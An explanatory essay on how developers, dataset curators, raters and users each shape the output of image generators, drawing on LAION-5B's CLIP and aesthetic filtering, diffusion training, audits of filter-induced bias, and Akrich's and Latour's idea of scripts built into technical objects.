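# Whose choices shape the output when a user directs a pretrained generative model

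## What a prompt decides and what it leaves open

A text-to-image model turns a written instruction, the prompt, into a picture. A large language model answers a prompt with text, such as an essay, a story or computer code. The makers of both kinds train them on a very large collection of pictures or writing, using a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output resembles that collection. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

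Several groups of people help shape each of those images. The developer is the organisation that trains the model or offers it as a product. A curator selects, filters or labels the training data, and may work for the developer or a separate organisation. The user directs the finished model, usually with a prompt and sometimes by changing settings or training the model further. Photographers and writers whose work is in the training data also contribute, often without knowing it.

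The prompt "a photo of a doctor at work" asks for a photograph, a doctor and some sign of work. It leaves open the doctor's sex and age, the country, the clothing, the lighting, the photographic style and smaller details such as whether a patient is in the room. These are unspecified attributes. A picture of a doctor has to show somebody of some apparent age, wearing something, in some light, even though a sentence can leave all of that out. A picture editor who gives the same seven words to a photographer leaves the same gaps, but one identifiable person then fills them and can explain the result afterwards. With an image model, the choices that fill them were made piecemeal over years, mostly before the user wrote the prompt.

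### From web page to picture

In August 2022 the British company Stability AI announced the release of Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download. The picture agency Getty Images later sued, and the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) records in unusual detail who did what.

People who make web pages attach a short description, the alt text, to many of their images. Common Crawl, a public archive, holds copies of such pages. LAION, a not-for-profit organisation in Hamburg, searched the archive for images with alt text, dropped pairs whose picture and words matched poorly on an automatic score, and published the rest as a list of web addresses and texts. Its LAION-5B dataset of March 2022 covered 5.85 billion pairs. Meanwhile, academic researchers in Munich and Heidelberg, with a colleague at the start-up Runway, had worked out the design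 of Stable Diffusion. Another start-up, Stability AI, gave two of the researchers access to a cluster of Amazon's computers to train it. Users who typed prompts in autumn 2022 came after all these people and organisations.

Some newer developers do more of the selecting and captioning themselves and rely less on the web's own descriptions. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes how the Nucleus AI team crawled the web for images, removed broken files and near-duplicates, and used classifiers to filter out unsafe, blurred or heavily watermarked images. Another program, calibrated on human ratings, scored each remaining image for beauty, and the team kept about 580 million that scored above 5.0. It then added some 115 million synthetic images. Captioning models described the images at three lengths, from one sentence to a full account of background and mood, which produced about 1.5 billion image-caption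 pairs in total. Late in training, the team gave the most weight to the best-looking and best-captioned images. People chose the cut-off, the raters' scale and the captioning models, and software applied those choices hundreds of millions of times. The team also took two components from the Qwen family of models, one that converts text into numbers and one that compresses images.

After this, many developers ask people to compare outputs and train the model further towards the ones they prefer. The Nucleus AI team skipped this step. The developer then builds a product around the model, with default settings and safety checks. In the system described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model screens each request before generation starts, and a monitoring model checks the finished image before the user sees it, so some images are generated but never shown.

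Users can inspect more of this for some models than for others. People who downloaded the first Stable Diffusion could run it on their own computers and, with enough skill, train it further on their own pictures. Its model card, a fact sheet released with the model, disclosed that the training data came from LAION-5B and contained adult material. Stability's cards for the later XL models no longer described how the company had trained them, and it published no weights for version 1.6, as the High Court of Justice noted. OpenAI's system card describes the training data only as public internet material, material from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers, a description that would fit almost any dataset. By contrast, the Nucleus AI team released its weights, code and dataset.

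| Stage | Who acts | Can the user see what they did? | Can the user change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Web authors, archives, curators | Only if the curator publishes the data | No |
| Filtering | Curators | Only if they publish their rules | No |
| Captioning | Web authors; curators, often through a captioning model | Only if the curator publishes the captions | No |
| Training | Developer | In part, where code and weights are public | Only by training a downloaded model further |
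| Tuning | Developer and the people who rate outputs | Rarely | Only by training a downloaded model further |
| Product settings | Developer | Those on display | Those with a control |
| Prompt | User | Yes, up to the moment of sending it | Yes |
| Image | The model, from random noise; then the developer's checks | Yes, unless a check blocks it | By editing it or trying again |

### How a model turns noise into a picture

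Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, and its training consists of repairing damage. The training program takes a picture with its caption, compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, and mixes in random noise. In the notation that Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, use for the process, the damaged picture is

z_t = α_t z_0 + σ_t ε

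where z_0 is the clean compressed picture, ε is the noise and t marks how far the damage has gone. As t rises, α_t shrinks and σ_t grows relative to it, until hardly anything but noise remains. The network receives the damaged picture z_t, the value of t and the caption c, and it produces an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(z_t, t, c). The program compares that estimate with the noise it really added and adjusts the weights θ to shrink the squared error, ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖². It repeats this over the whole dataset.

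When the noise is light, the network can work mostly from the picture itself, but heavy noise leaves little of the picture, so the caption becomes the best available clue. The estimate with the smallest squared error is then an average of the training pictures that could be under the noise, given that caption. If most pictures with "doctor" in the caption show men in white coats, the estimate leans towards a man in a white coat without anyone having to write a rule for it.

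To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes a little of it, and the cycle repeats, 28 times in the tests by Yamamoto and colleagues. A setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly each step pushes the image towards the prompt. A decoder then expands the result to full size. The model does not store the training pictures, so they play no direct part in generation, but, as the High Court of Justice put it, "a large part of its functionality is indirectly controlled via the training data".

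Yamamoto and colleagues also looked at when the details a prompt leaves open are decided. They trained a language model to read the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 partway through generation and answer questions about the final picture, including details the prompt had never mentioned. For example, one prompt was "capital letter a", and the question was about the letter's colour, which was dark green in the final picture. Across 3,000 such questions, answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint were nearly as good at step 6 as at step 21, while answers about texture, clothing, hair and colour improved a great deal between those steps. In the running example, the light in the consulting room would probably be decided before the white coat. However, a poor answer at step 6 may only mean that the reading model missed information that was already present, and the experiment covered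 only one image model.

### Text models, and products that combine the two

A text model's training needs no captions, because the next token, or small piece of text, in any existing text serves as the right answer. The model uses no noise and writes one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and everything written so far. It has to fill in the same details that a prompt leaves open, but at different moments. A story about a doctor can run for several sentences without settling the doctor's sex. Once the model draws a "he" or a "she", the rest of the story tends to stay consistent with it.

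Current products combine language models with image generation. OpenAI's earlier DALL·E was a separate diffusion model, but the image generator described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) is part of ChatGPT. It is autoregressive, meaning that it builds its output piece by piece, as a text model does. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* likewise describes making images as a native ability of its Gemini models. The "thinking mode" described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) adds web search and a reasoning stage between a basic prompt and the picture. A language model may also reword the request before it reaches the image model. In an example from OpenAI's documentation for programmers, the rewording adds a "warm, heartwarming style" to a plain request for a cat hugging an otter.

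### Who controls the gaps

One formula covers all these systems, whatever their design. Let c be the prompt, x the finished image and a a full set of values for the unspecified attributes, such as "woman, about fifty, Brazil, green scrubs, daylight, press photograph". Then

p(x|c) = Σ_a p(a|c) p(x|a,c)

The left side is the probability of getting a particular image from the prompt. On the right, p(a|c) is the probability that the gaps get filled in one particular way, and p(x|a,c) is the probability of getting that image once they are filled that way. The sum runs over all the ways of filling them. The formula accounts for where an image came from, so a program doesn't have to carry out the calculation in this order.

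The user chooses the prompt c, but other people have already fixed p(a|c), the probability that a picture made from that prompt has attributes a. If a model copied its training data perfectly and nobody tuned it afterwards, p(a|c) would be the share of pictures with attributes a among those whose captions fit the prompt. Curators would then set it by choosing which pictures and captions to keep. In practice, developers shift it again with tuning and product settings. A user who changes the prompt to "a photo of a woman doctor at work" gets a different distribution, which other people also fixed. The new prompt usually produces a woman, but not always. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked the image model Qwen-Image for "a woman mover helping with relocation" and got a man in every picture they sampled.

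The distribution can also change while the prompt stays the same. OpenAI shut down gpt-image-1 in October 2026, so a business that had settled on a prompt for that model now has to send it to a successor, whose p(a|c) may differ.

Users can't easily notice any of this because they see only a few outputs. If a hypothetical model showed nine in ten doctors as men, four pictures in a row would all show men about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). With an even split, this would still happen one time in sixteen, so a user who gets four men can't tell from that alone which model they have. A developer can estimate the split by running the prompt ten thousand times and counting the results.

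Dai and colleagues did such a count on a smaller scale. They wrote 1,831 scenes that leave a stereotyped attribute open, generated three pictures of each with Qwen-Image, and had another AI model judge the results. The pictures showed the stereotype in 52% of cases and its opposite in 5%, with neither recognisable in the rest. A stricter judge put the figures at 37% and 3.5%. These rates don't apply to ordinary prompts, because the researchers started with 4,705 candidate scenes and kept those in which Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype. A follow-up test is more informative about p(a|c). The researchers reran 300 of the kept scenes and 300 of the rejected ones from fresh noise, and 61% of the kept scenes leaned towards the stereotype again, against 9% of the rejected ones. A lean that persists under new noise comes from the model and the prompt rather than from chance.

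*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) uses almost the same example. The prompt "a doctor" may consistently produce a man in a white coat, although it mentions neither sex nor clothing, and the paper calls this "attribute hallucination". The term fits a single picture badly, since a picture that clearly shows a doctor will almost always show some clothing. It makes more sense as a criticism of the consistency, where p(a|c) puts nearly all its weight on one kind of doctor.

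An attribute that no prompt mentioned can be disputed in court. Stability accepted that Stable Diffusion could produce pictures bearing Getty's watermark, and Getty argued that this happened in normal use. Stability replied that such a picture results from what the user does with the model, that the company is not legally responsible for it, and that the watermark appears only through the user's "wilful contrivance". The dispute raises the questions of whose choices fill the gaps that a prompt leaves open and who is responsible for the result, and both apply equally to the doctor.

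## Scripts in artifacts: how objects carry their makers' decisions

Sociologists asked whose choices shape the use of an object long before anyone trained an image model. The question belongs to science and technology studies, which examines how people make technology and how technology affects what people do. The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich gave one answer in "The De-Scription of Technical Objects," a chapter in Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992).

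The designer of a device has to guess who will use it, what those people want and know how to do, and what else they will have available, such as spare parts or a repairer. The designer then chooses materials, shapes and connections to suit that guess. Akrich calls this work inscription and its result a script. Like a film script, it sets out roles, actions and a setting, but users may not follow it. One of her examples, taken from an earlier study of tools, is an Angolan hoe with two handles for women who carry children on their backs. Someone who had never been to Angola could tell from the hoe's shape whom its makers had in mind.

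Few objects make their designers' decisions easy to see. Designers can describe the user they imagined, called the projected user, but they may be wrong about who will use the device. Real users may have adapted to it so fully that they no longer notice what it requires of them. Akrich therefore goes back and forth between the projected user and the real one, looking for cases where they clash, such as breakdowns, disputes and devices that have moved to another country. She calls this method de-scription.

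### The lighting kit

A French government agency wanted to promote new energy sources, provide lighting in poorer countries and help French makers of solar cells find a market. This led to a kit with a solar panel, a battery and a fluorescent lamp. The kit seemed very simple to Akrich when she first heard its designers talk about it, but in Africa she found installers and households struggling with it. She traced their difficulties to decisions that had each been made for a sensible reason.

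| Designers' choice | Their reason | Result in use |
|---|---|---|
| Short wires of fixed length | Longer wires would reduce performance | The kit did not fit rooms of different sizes |
| Non-standard plugs | To stop people interfering with the kit | Users could not easily change the wiring |
| Watertight batteries | To prevent tampering and maintenance problems | Markets outside the capital did not stock replacements |
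| Direct current | Converting it would waste much of the power | The contractor banned local electricians, who knew only alternating current |
| No separate switch in the circuit | People might use it to get into the system | The only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach |

The contractor promised to visit twice a year, so a household whose lamp failed between visits had to wait. Yet nobody had set out to exclude the users. Akrich explains that the designers' real clients were the agency that donated the kits and the government that received them. Those clients wanted equipment that would work under all circumstances, so the designers protected it from the people who would use it. Their projected user would sit under the lamp and touch nothing. Akrich writes that if the real users had been that docile, she would never have noticed how many instructions the designers had built in.

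A year earlier, Akrich (1991) had argued more generally in *L'analyse socio-technique* that every design decision divides tasks between the object and its surroundings. Her example is an inventor who designed a solar-powered television for African villages. He expected bad roads and few skilled repairers, so he chose a tough casing with fine grilles to keep out dust. He also put the electronics in about six sealed boxes that slide in and out like drawers, each with a plug that fits only its own slot. A travelling technician swaps boxes until the picture comes back, and a central workshop repairs the faulty one. This design split repair work into two jobs and left the travelling technician very little to decide. The inventor's knowledge of village conditions came partly from two African employees in his Paris laboratory, so the design depended a lot on how well they could represent conditions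 across Africa.

### Users who follow a script and users who don't

In *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), the French sociologist Bruno Latour uses the word "delegation" for handing a task over to an object or another person. His example is a door that visitors keep leaving open in winter. The building's managers could try to train every visitor, hire a porter, or fit a strong spring. The spring replaces the porter, but it slams the door, so visitors have to learn to pass through quickly and not too close together. Latour calls the behaviour that a device imposes on its users "prescription", a term he takes from his collaborator Akrich. A hydraulic closer shuts the door gently, but it gets its energy from the push of whoever opens it. Latour's small nephews and his grandmother could not push hard enough, and people carrying packages also had trouble.

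Latour also describes a car that flashed a light and sounded an alarm until the driver fastened the seat belt. He found this so irritating that he had his mechanics disconnect the sensor. Engineers then designed a belt that straps the driver in when the door closes, which the driver can avoid only by driving with the door open.

Akrich and Latour name such moves in a short glossary, also in Bijker and Law. Users subscribe to what a device prescribes when they accept it, and engage in de-inscription when they try to escape or renegotiate it. Their own plan is an antiprogram, although which side has the program depends on the observer. A designer who changes the device in response engages in re-inscription. In the glossary's example, a hotel manager who wants guests to leave their keys at the front desk first asks them, then puts up a notice, and finally attaches a heavy metal weight to each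 key. Some guests who ignored the notice now hand in the key because it is a nuisance to carry.

Designers and users of solar kits in French Polynesia had a similar contest. A full discharge damages the battery, so the designers added a regulator that cut the current when the charge ran low. They chose this over a meter that would let users plan because they did not trust people to put the battery ahead of their immediate wants. A larger system would have cost more. When the power went off while users were watching television, they telephoned the electrician. Tired of evening repairs, the electrician fitted a fused bypass that kept the set running until morning. In Africa, villagers installed a lighting kit in a mosque, a use nobody had imagined, and lengthened the wires. Artists do much the same thing when they work around an image model's tendencies.

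The British sociologist Steve Woolgar described how designers at a computer company script the use of their machines, which he called "configuring the user". He treats the machine as a text and its users as readers. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Users, Uses and Usability*, he counts salespeople, lawyers and the finance department, as well as engineers, among those "establishing parameters for readers' actions". So even a desktop computer's script had many authors, including people who weren't designers.

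Later researchers found this picture too one-sided. *Reconfiguring the user* draws on observation of rapid application development, a way of building software that involves users throughout, and argues that users and employers configure designers too. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams single out Woolgar's paper as a reason for the field to pay more attention to method. They want researchers to link a series of studies instead of relying on snapshots. That advice suits image models because developers replace them often.

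### The dispute over Moses's bridges

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner tells the best-known story of a purpose built into an object, though the story may not be true. Winner says that Robert Moses, who directed public works in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s, ordered some two hundred overpasses on Long Island's parkways to be built too low for twelve-foot buses. This would have made it hard for poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, to reach Jones Beach, Moses's most admired park. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

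Bernward Joerges re-examined the evidence in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). American parkways were closed to buses and lorries anyway, with one exception near Washington, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even under high bridges. People could also reach the beaches by railway and ordinary roads. The only evidence Joerges found for the motive was two conversations Caro had decades later, one with Moses's engineer Sidney Shapiro and one with a regional planner. Joerges calls Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel", but he thinks the bridges have lost much of their power as an explanation.

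Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, also had doubts, which he describes in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, available on Bunk. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021) reports that he then compared the clearances of 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 on other parkways of the time and found Moses's substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives an average of 107.6 inches on the eastbound side, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet. Campanella agrees with Joerges that the ban on buses was normal and had nothing to do with race. But the other parkways had the same ban, so it cannot explain why Moses built lower than his contemporaries. The measurements make Shapiro's account more believable but don't prove the motive. They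 also don't answer Joerges's point about the other routes, so Moses may have intended the exclusion and largely failed to achieve it.

Winner's wider argument does not depend on the Moses example. He describes how Cyrus McCormick II's reaper factory in Chicago spent about $500,000 in the 1880s on moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost. McCormick wanted to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union, and he abandoned the machines after three years, once the union was broken. His purpose lay more in the decision to install the machines than in their shape. Winner also points to buildings and buses that disabled people could not use, which he attributes to long neglect.

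Winner's most useful case for image models is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton but sold for more than $50,000, so only large farms could afford it. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the end of that decade about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. As far as he knew, nobody had planned this. He blames a research system that had favoured large farms for decades, so the "technological deck" was stacked in advance.

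Akrich worried that Winner's approach could lead to the belief that technology determines how people live. In Ivory Coast, the planners of the electricity network wanted villages to divide their shared land permanently into private plots and public space. Their political aims were plain, but they still had to persuade people. Villages agreed because they wanted electricity and expected better teachers and health care to follow.

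### Values in the object or in its use

The philosopher Joseph Pitt argues that artifacts are value-neutral because only people have values, which they express in what they decide to make and how they use it. On this view, any prejudice belonged to Moses rather than to his bridges. Winner answers that describing artifacts only as tools that people use leaves out what the design settles before anyone uses them. A nine-foot bridge stops a twelve-foot bus regardless of the driver's values. Pitt could accept that and still say that the values belong to the man who ordered the bridge. On the question of whose choices shape an outcome, the two positions are closer than they look, because both lead back to a person who decided the bridge's height.

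In *Artifacts and Attachment*, the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek (2005) notes that architects install revolving doors to keep out draughts. The doors also keep out people in wheelchairs, which nobody explicitly intended. Verbeek argues that the word "script" wrongly suggests that such an effect sits inside the object. In his view, it arises between a particular door and a particular person, since the same door makes one visitor comfortable and shuts another out. He says one can understand what a door does without knowing how it came to do it.

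Akrich could reply that she never relied on intention alone, since she found the lighting kit's script only by watching people use it. Verbeek is still right that the designers' plans would not have been enough to predict the kit's effects. His decision to set origins aside makes sense for studying how people live with things, but it is less helpful for finding out whether anybody could have chosen a different door.

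### Does a trained model have a script?

A person chose the length of each wire in the lighting kit, but the training program set every weight in Stable Diffusion. No engineer could point to the weight that puts the doctor in a white coat.

However, people make many decisions around the weights, and Akrich's account fits those well. When the Nucleus AI team filtered its images for beauty, it was guessing that users want attractive pictures. When it captioned images at three lengths, it presumably expected some users to type a sentence and others a paragraph. A product whose only control is a prompt box is designed for users who can describe the picture they want in words.

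The finished model also does some of the work and leaves the rest to the user. A user who is happy with the model's default doctor can just type "a photo of a doctor at work", but one who wants a woman of fifty in green scrubs has to add those details and may still not get them. As with Latour's door closer, only some users have to make the extra effort.

The idea of a script explains some attributes the user didn't specify better than others, depending on how they got into the output. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divide bias in computer systems into types in a related way, but the distinction here depends on what the makers knew and wanted.

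Some attributes of the output are there because somebody wanted them. The Nucleus AI team did not want watermarks, and the rewording in OpenAI's cat-and-otter example added warmth the user had not asked for. Akrich's concept covers intended features like these, but it needs one adjustment because training only makes a result more likely, whereas a short wire is always short. A model's script is therefore the whole distribution p(a|c), the probability of each way of filling the gaps, and one picture is not enough to show it.

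Other attributes are side effects that somebody foresaw and accepted. The contractor who banned local electricians wanted to protect the solar panel, but he almost certainly knew the ban would make it harder for a household to get a dead lamp fixed. Suppose a curator finds that a beauty filter has removed most of the plain snapshots of clinics, but keeps the filter because it makes the model's pictures look better. The model will then tend to show doctors in flattering lighting. In a real case, whoever wrote the model card for the first Stable Diffusion knew that the training data contained adult material, and the model was still released.

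Akrich's concept also covers accepted side effects, since a script includes everything a design requires of its users, whatever the reason. But it does not separate these side effects from accidents. A designer who never thought about large rooms could produce the same short wire as one who considered them and decided that performance mattered more. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs meeting minutes, test results or a document like the model card.

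The concept of inscription fits least well when everyone passed on a pattern without noticing it. Inscription, as Akrich defines it, requires a designer with some idea of the future user. The photographers who took pictures of doctors and the web authors who described them weren't designing anything for the users of an image generator. If the curators and the developer never counted how many of those doctors were men, the model acquired a skew towards men that nobody chose.

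One way to keep the term "script" is to say that the developer tacitly assumed the web's depictions of doctors would be good enough for its users. Akrich's designers also had tacit assumptions, which is why the mosque surprised them. But nobody chose the share of male doctors the way somebody chose the wires that proved too short for the mosque. Winner's harvester is a closer match, because a long history of other people's decisions also produced a lopsided result there without anyone plotting it.

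In their glossary, Akrich and Latour treat authorship as something people settle afterwards, through a process they call ascription. Harbers (2005), in *Inside the Politics of Technology*, describes an example that followed the crash of a Dutch F-16 in a residential area. Suspicion moved from the pilot to the control tower and the maintenance crew, until investigators found that a small metal pin in the engine had snapped. The blame could still have fallen on the service engineers, the Air Force or the manufacturer, and in the end the manufacturer took it.

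People could likewise treat whoever gets the blame for a model's tendency as its author, but then a script would no longer be evidence of what anyone decided. It seems better to use "script" for what the finished model requires of its users, and "inscription" only where somebody made a decision.

Unnoticed patterns are also the hardest to find by Akrich's method, which depends on a clash between an object and its users. Akrich and Latour accept that there is nothing to describe when everything runs smoothly. A user who expects a male doctor and gets one notices nothing, and a user who expected a woman has too few pictures to identify a pattern. Finding these patterns requires counting, as Dai and colleagues did with Qwen-Image, instead of field observation.

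A count like that also changes what the developer knows, even if the weights stay the same. If the developer reads the results and then releases a new version with the same lean, it has accepted the lean as a side effect and can no longer call it unnoticed.

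## Choosing the training data

Curators of web-scale datasets can't look at everything they select, so they write rules that software applies. According to Buschek and Thorp's *Models All The Way Down* (2024), a full-time worker would need 781 years to look at every picture in LAION-5B, the dataset behind the first Stable Diffusion, for one second each. The curators' rules are inscriptions in Akrich's sense, but their effects on who and what appears in the data have sometimes surprised the people who wrote them.

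### How LAION built its dataset

LAION's volunteers worked without pay, with sponsorship from Stability AI and from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe the process, which ran from September 2021 to January 2022:

1. The team took snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, which publishes a new one about once a month. A recent snapshot covered around 3 billion pages.
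2. A program picked out the images with alt text.
3. A language detector sorted the alt texts into English, other languages, and texts it could not place, which were often names of products or places.
4. About 300 small rented machines downloaded the images. The team dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, as well as redundant, very large and possibly malicious files.
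5. CLIP, a model made by OpenAI, scored how well each text matched its image. The team removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26. About 90% of the original 50 billion images went at this step.
6. Classifiers estimated how likely each remaining image was to be pornographic or to carry a watermark. The team tried to remove illegal images, but it kept offensive ones and tagged them, so that whoever used the dataset could decide. The tags marked 3% of the images as unsafe.

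Of the 5.85 billion pairs that remained, 2.32 billion had English text, 2.26 billion had text in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion had text in no clear language.

The CLIP score did most of the selecting. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts, which it did not release. The model turns an image into one list of numbers, u, and a text into another, v. Its training pushed the two lists towards the same direction whenever the image and text belonged together. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

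s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Two lists pointing in the same direction would score 1, but Buschek and Thorp found that only 22,645 pairs in LAION-5B scored above 0.5. If LAION had set its cut-offs 0.01 higher, it would have lost another 937 million pairs, or 16% of the dataset.

A high score does not guarantee a good description. The highest scores mostly go to pictures that contain the words of their own alt text, such as slides or book covers. Alt text is meant to help people who use screen readers, but many site owners write it for search engines. Shopify, a platform for online shops, accounts for 140 million pairs in LAION-5B, and Buschek and Thorp note that its sellers often write alt text to improve their search ranking. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) found in *Who's in and who's out?* that pictures from stock photo sites in a similar dataset passed a CLIP filter at much higher rates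 than average. A stock photo of a doctor therefore probably had a better chance of being included than other pictures of doctors, and some of the included stock photos had watermarks.

### Whose taste the aesthetic score records

The team that trained Stable Diffusion used a further filter, which LAION had also built. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes how Schuhmann and his colleagues trained a small model to predict people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" They then ran the model on the images with English captions. About 1.2 billion scored 4.5 or higher, 600 million scored 5 or higher, and 625,000 scored 6.5 or higher.

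The first Stable Diffusion used the images that scored at least 5 for visual appeal, about a quarter of the English image-text pairs. According to Schuhmann and colleagues' training schedule, 905,000 of about 1.34 million steps used images selected for visual appeal.

The predictor could learn only the taste of the people whose ratings trained it. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used code, documentation and an unlisted video to trace those ratings to three collections.

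| Collection | Images | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 photographs | Users of dpchallenge.com, a photography contest site | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 AI-generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images, mainly of logos | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

Buschek and Thorp conclude that a very small group of people had an outsized influence on what image models treat as attractive. They mention "a handful of esoteric nerds" and a 65-year-old mechanical engineer in Wisconsin. This fairly describes SAC, where the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings. Most SAC images had a single rating, so those 50 people alone determined the scores of more than a quarter of the images the predictor learned from.

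The description fits the photographs less well. The top 50 reviewers on dpchallenge.com have written over 7.5 million reviews, but AVA contains about 54 million ratings, so these reviewers can't have supplied more than about a seventh of them. AVA had many raters, but they were similar to one another. Of the 41 top reviewers who give a location, 95% live in the United States, Canada or Europe. The raters were also voting in contests with set themes, such as skyscapes, and rating how good a picture is for its theme is not quite the same as answering "How much do you like this image?"

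The predictor also reflects the taste of Schuhmann, a German high school teacher who founded LAION. He chose the final design because its rankings looked best to him and his colleagues, although some alternatives predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. In the video he asked for volunteers to improve on it, but LAION had released no successor by January 2026, when Taylor and colleagues were writing.

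Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the museum's African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian collections. In a second collection, of mostly Western paintings, 208 of 214 works by the Paris street painter Édouard Cortès scored 6.5 or higher, compared with one of 762 by Picasso.

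Stable Diffusion's cut-off was 5, though, so the median scores in the same audit are a better guide to what it excluded. European paintings had a median of 5.73 and Islamic art 4.56, so a cut-off of 5 would remove more than half of the Islamic works and keep most of the European paintings. Taylor and colleagues describe the predictor's preferences as an "imperial gaze". However, the museum's department of European sculpture and decorative arts had a median of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Much of the gap may therefore be between flat pictures and photographs of objects, rather than between European art and other art. It is harder to explain the difference between painting styles this way, because landscapes, with a median of 5.87, and abstract paintings, with 4.94, are both flat pictures.

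### What else a filter removes

A filter can change the mix of people in a dataset without anyone having written a rule about people. Suppose a group g makes up a share π_g of the pictures before filtering, and a fraction r_g of its pictures pass. Its share afterwards is

π′_g = π_g r_g / Σ_h π_h r_h

where the sum runs over all the groups. Shares stay the same only if every group passes at the same rate. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* illustrates this with a dataset of half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, only a third of the remaining pictures show dogs, and a model trained on them will tend to produce more cats.

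In 2022, OpenAI used classifiers to keep violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL·E 2. It trained them on a few hundred examples in each category, then asked people to label difficult cases. It set the cut-offs to catch nearly all harmful images, even if that meant losing harmless ones. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break the company's rules.

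To check the result, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image model, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered version produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, while the filtered version produced almost only men. OpenAI published no counts for these pictures, but it found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may themselves have been biased.

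OpenAI's repair was to make some of the surviving pictures count for more in training. In the example with the animals, doubling the weight of every dog picture restores the balance. For real pictures, nobody had to list the groups in advance. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture x came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, showing it equal numbers from each, and gave each picture the weight

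w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier assigns a picture an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data, that picture gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. When the classifier is trained on equal numbers of pictures from each dataset, this ratio estimates how much more common such pictures were before filtering, so weighting pictures by it restores the original proportions.

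The method works only if the classifier is fairly crude. A crude classifier recognises only broad types of picture, so if the filters removed many beach photographs of women, for example, it gives extra weight to the similar ones that passed. A perfect classifier would learn exactly which pictures the filters had deleted and give all the remaining ones the same weight, leaving the balance of the dataset unchanged.

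After OpenAI reweighted the training data, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original level, and the model's pictures were much closer to those of the unfiltered version. The unfiltered version also showed more men than women as chief executives. OpenAI aimed to undo only the bias that its filters had added, and it described bias in the original data as a separate and difficult problem.

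The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that, for this model, OpenAI made its broad filters for sexual and violent images less strict and added narrower ones for particular kinds of content, partly to reduce the bias against generating women.

Filtering by CLIP score has side effects too, although the score isn't meant to detect sexual content. Hong and colleagues studied DataComp, an academic benchmark for comparing ways of filtering image data. Like DataComp's own researchers, they scored its small pool of 12.8 million image-text pairs with CLIP and kept the top 30%. They then compared pass rates between groups of people. Because the pairs weren't labeled with information about the people in them, they searched the texts for identity words and ran Amazon's face-analysis software on a sample of 100,000 images. The software found exactly one face in each of about 11,000 images.

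Before filtering, the software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female. After filtering, it was 63.9% more, so the female share fell from about 41% to about 38%. The effect also depended on age. Girls and young women passed the filter more often than boys and young men, but older women passed less often than older men. Texts with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than texts with other identity words. Hong and colleagues call it "exclusion amplification" when a group that is already rare in the pool also passes less often.

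When CLIP sorted the faces by race, those it grouped as Asian passed least often and those it grouped as Black most often, with White faces towards the lower end. These labels are rough, and the study does not show that a person's sex or race caused a picture to fail. Pictures of some groups may come from websites with worse alt text, but the dataset ends up with fewer of them whatever the cause.

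Language made a larger difference. English texts were 35.5% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed the filter, compared with 30% of the whole pool, so English would make up about 57% of the filtered data. This result doesn't apply directly to LAION-5B, because LAION scored other languages with a multilingual version of CLIP and a lower cut-off. English makes up only about 40% of LAION-5B. The Stable Diffusion team then started training on the English part alone.

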